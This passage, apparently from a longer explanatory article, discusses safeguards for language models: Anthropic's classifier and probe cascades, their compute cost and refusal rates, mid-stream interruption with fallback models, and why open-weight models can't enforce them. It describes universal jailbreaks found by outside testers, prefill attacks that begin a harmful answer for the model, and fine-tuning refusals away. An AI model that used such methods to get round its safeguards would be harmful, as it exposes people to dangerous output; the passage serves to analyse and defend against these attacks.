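The final system clearly saves a lot of compute. Anthropic puts its overhead at about 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the rate in the last row is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Given chance variation, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the rate measured for the older pair. Testers in the programme found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but outside experts found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

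Most of the fall in refusal rates probably came from changes other than the new architecture. Anthropic compares the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of 87%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

The probe is only partly outside the model. It detects signs of harm that the model often fails to act on, and software then stops the output. The probe's errors overlapped less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' errors did with each other, and combining the probe with an external classifier gave the best protection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade for Google's models, in which the cost depends on how many cases fall between two thresholds.

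Cunningham and colleagues' attack tests all concerned weapons of mass destruction, so they are weaker evidence about fraud or harassment, where the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends them. Even a good text classifier can let some harmful words through before it has enough evidence to stop the answer, as happened with the checks on streaming video.

### When a classifier interrupts an answer

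Several current Claude models run with classifiers like these. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the classifiers can block a request before any output or partway through an answer, and legitimate work in biology or computer security can trigger them. After a block, the developer has to remove or reword the turn that caused it to avoid further blocks, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

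Developers can also have another Claude model take over when a classifier interrupts an answer. If the answer was being streamed to the user, the second model continues from the part already written, which puts it in much the same position as a prefilled model. If it was not, the second model starts afresh. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model, so the second one may have its own classifiers, but in the streamed case its training to stop midway is a useful second protection.

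### Models that anyone can run

None of this binds someone who downloads a model's weights. That person controls how the answer begins, which token comes next and whether any classifier runs. The only protection that comes with the weights is what training has put into them, and Struppek and colleagues' survey shows how little this has helped when the user supplies the opening of the answer.

Users can also fine-tune trained refusals away, but that takes data, computing power and some skill, whereas prefilling takes a few typed words. Training a model to break off midway would therefore raise the effort needed, even though it can't stop a determined user. If safety had to come from outside the model, open-weight models could have very little of it.

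The same open model can be better protected when a company hosts it for customers, because the company can refuse prefills and add classifiers.

For hosted models, the two kinds of protection mostly complement each other. Suppose a model completes 20% of the harmful answers that someone else has begun, and a classifier misses 5% of those. If the misses are unrelated to the model's failures, 1% get through. In practice the figure would be higher, because a good disguise can mislead both the model and the classifier. Improving the model's own ability to stop leaves fewer harmful answers for the classifier to catch.

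The positions do conflict over whether training alone could ever be enough. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes that a persistently bad component survives training, but no test so far has shown a model without one. A provider that hosts its model doesn't need to wait for the answer. Cunningham and colleagues propose work both outside and inside the model, using classifier signals while the model chooses its words and training models to resist requests to disguise their output.
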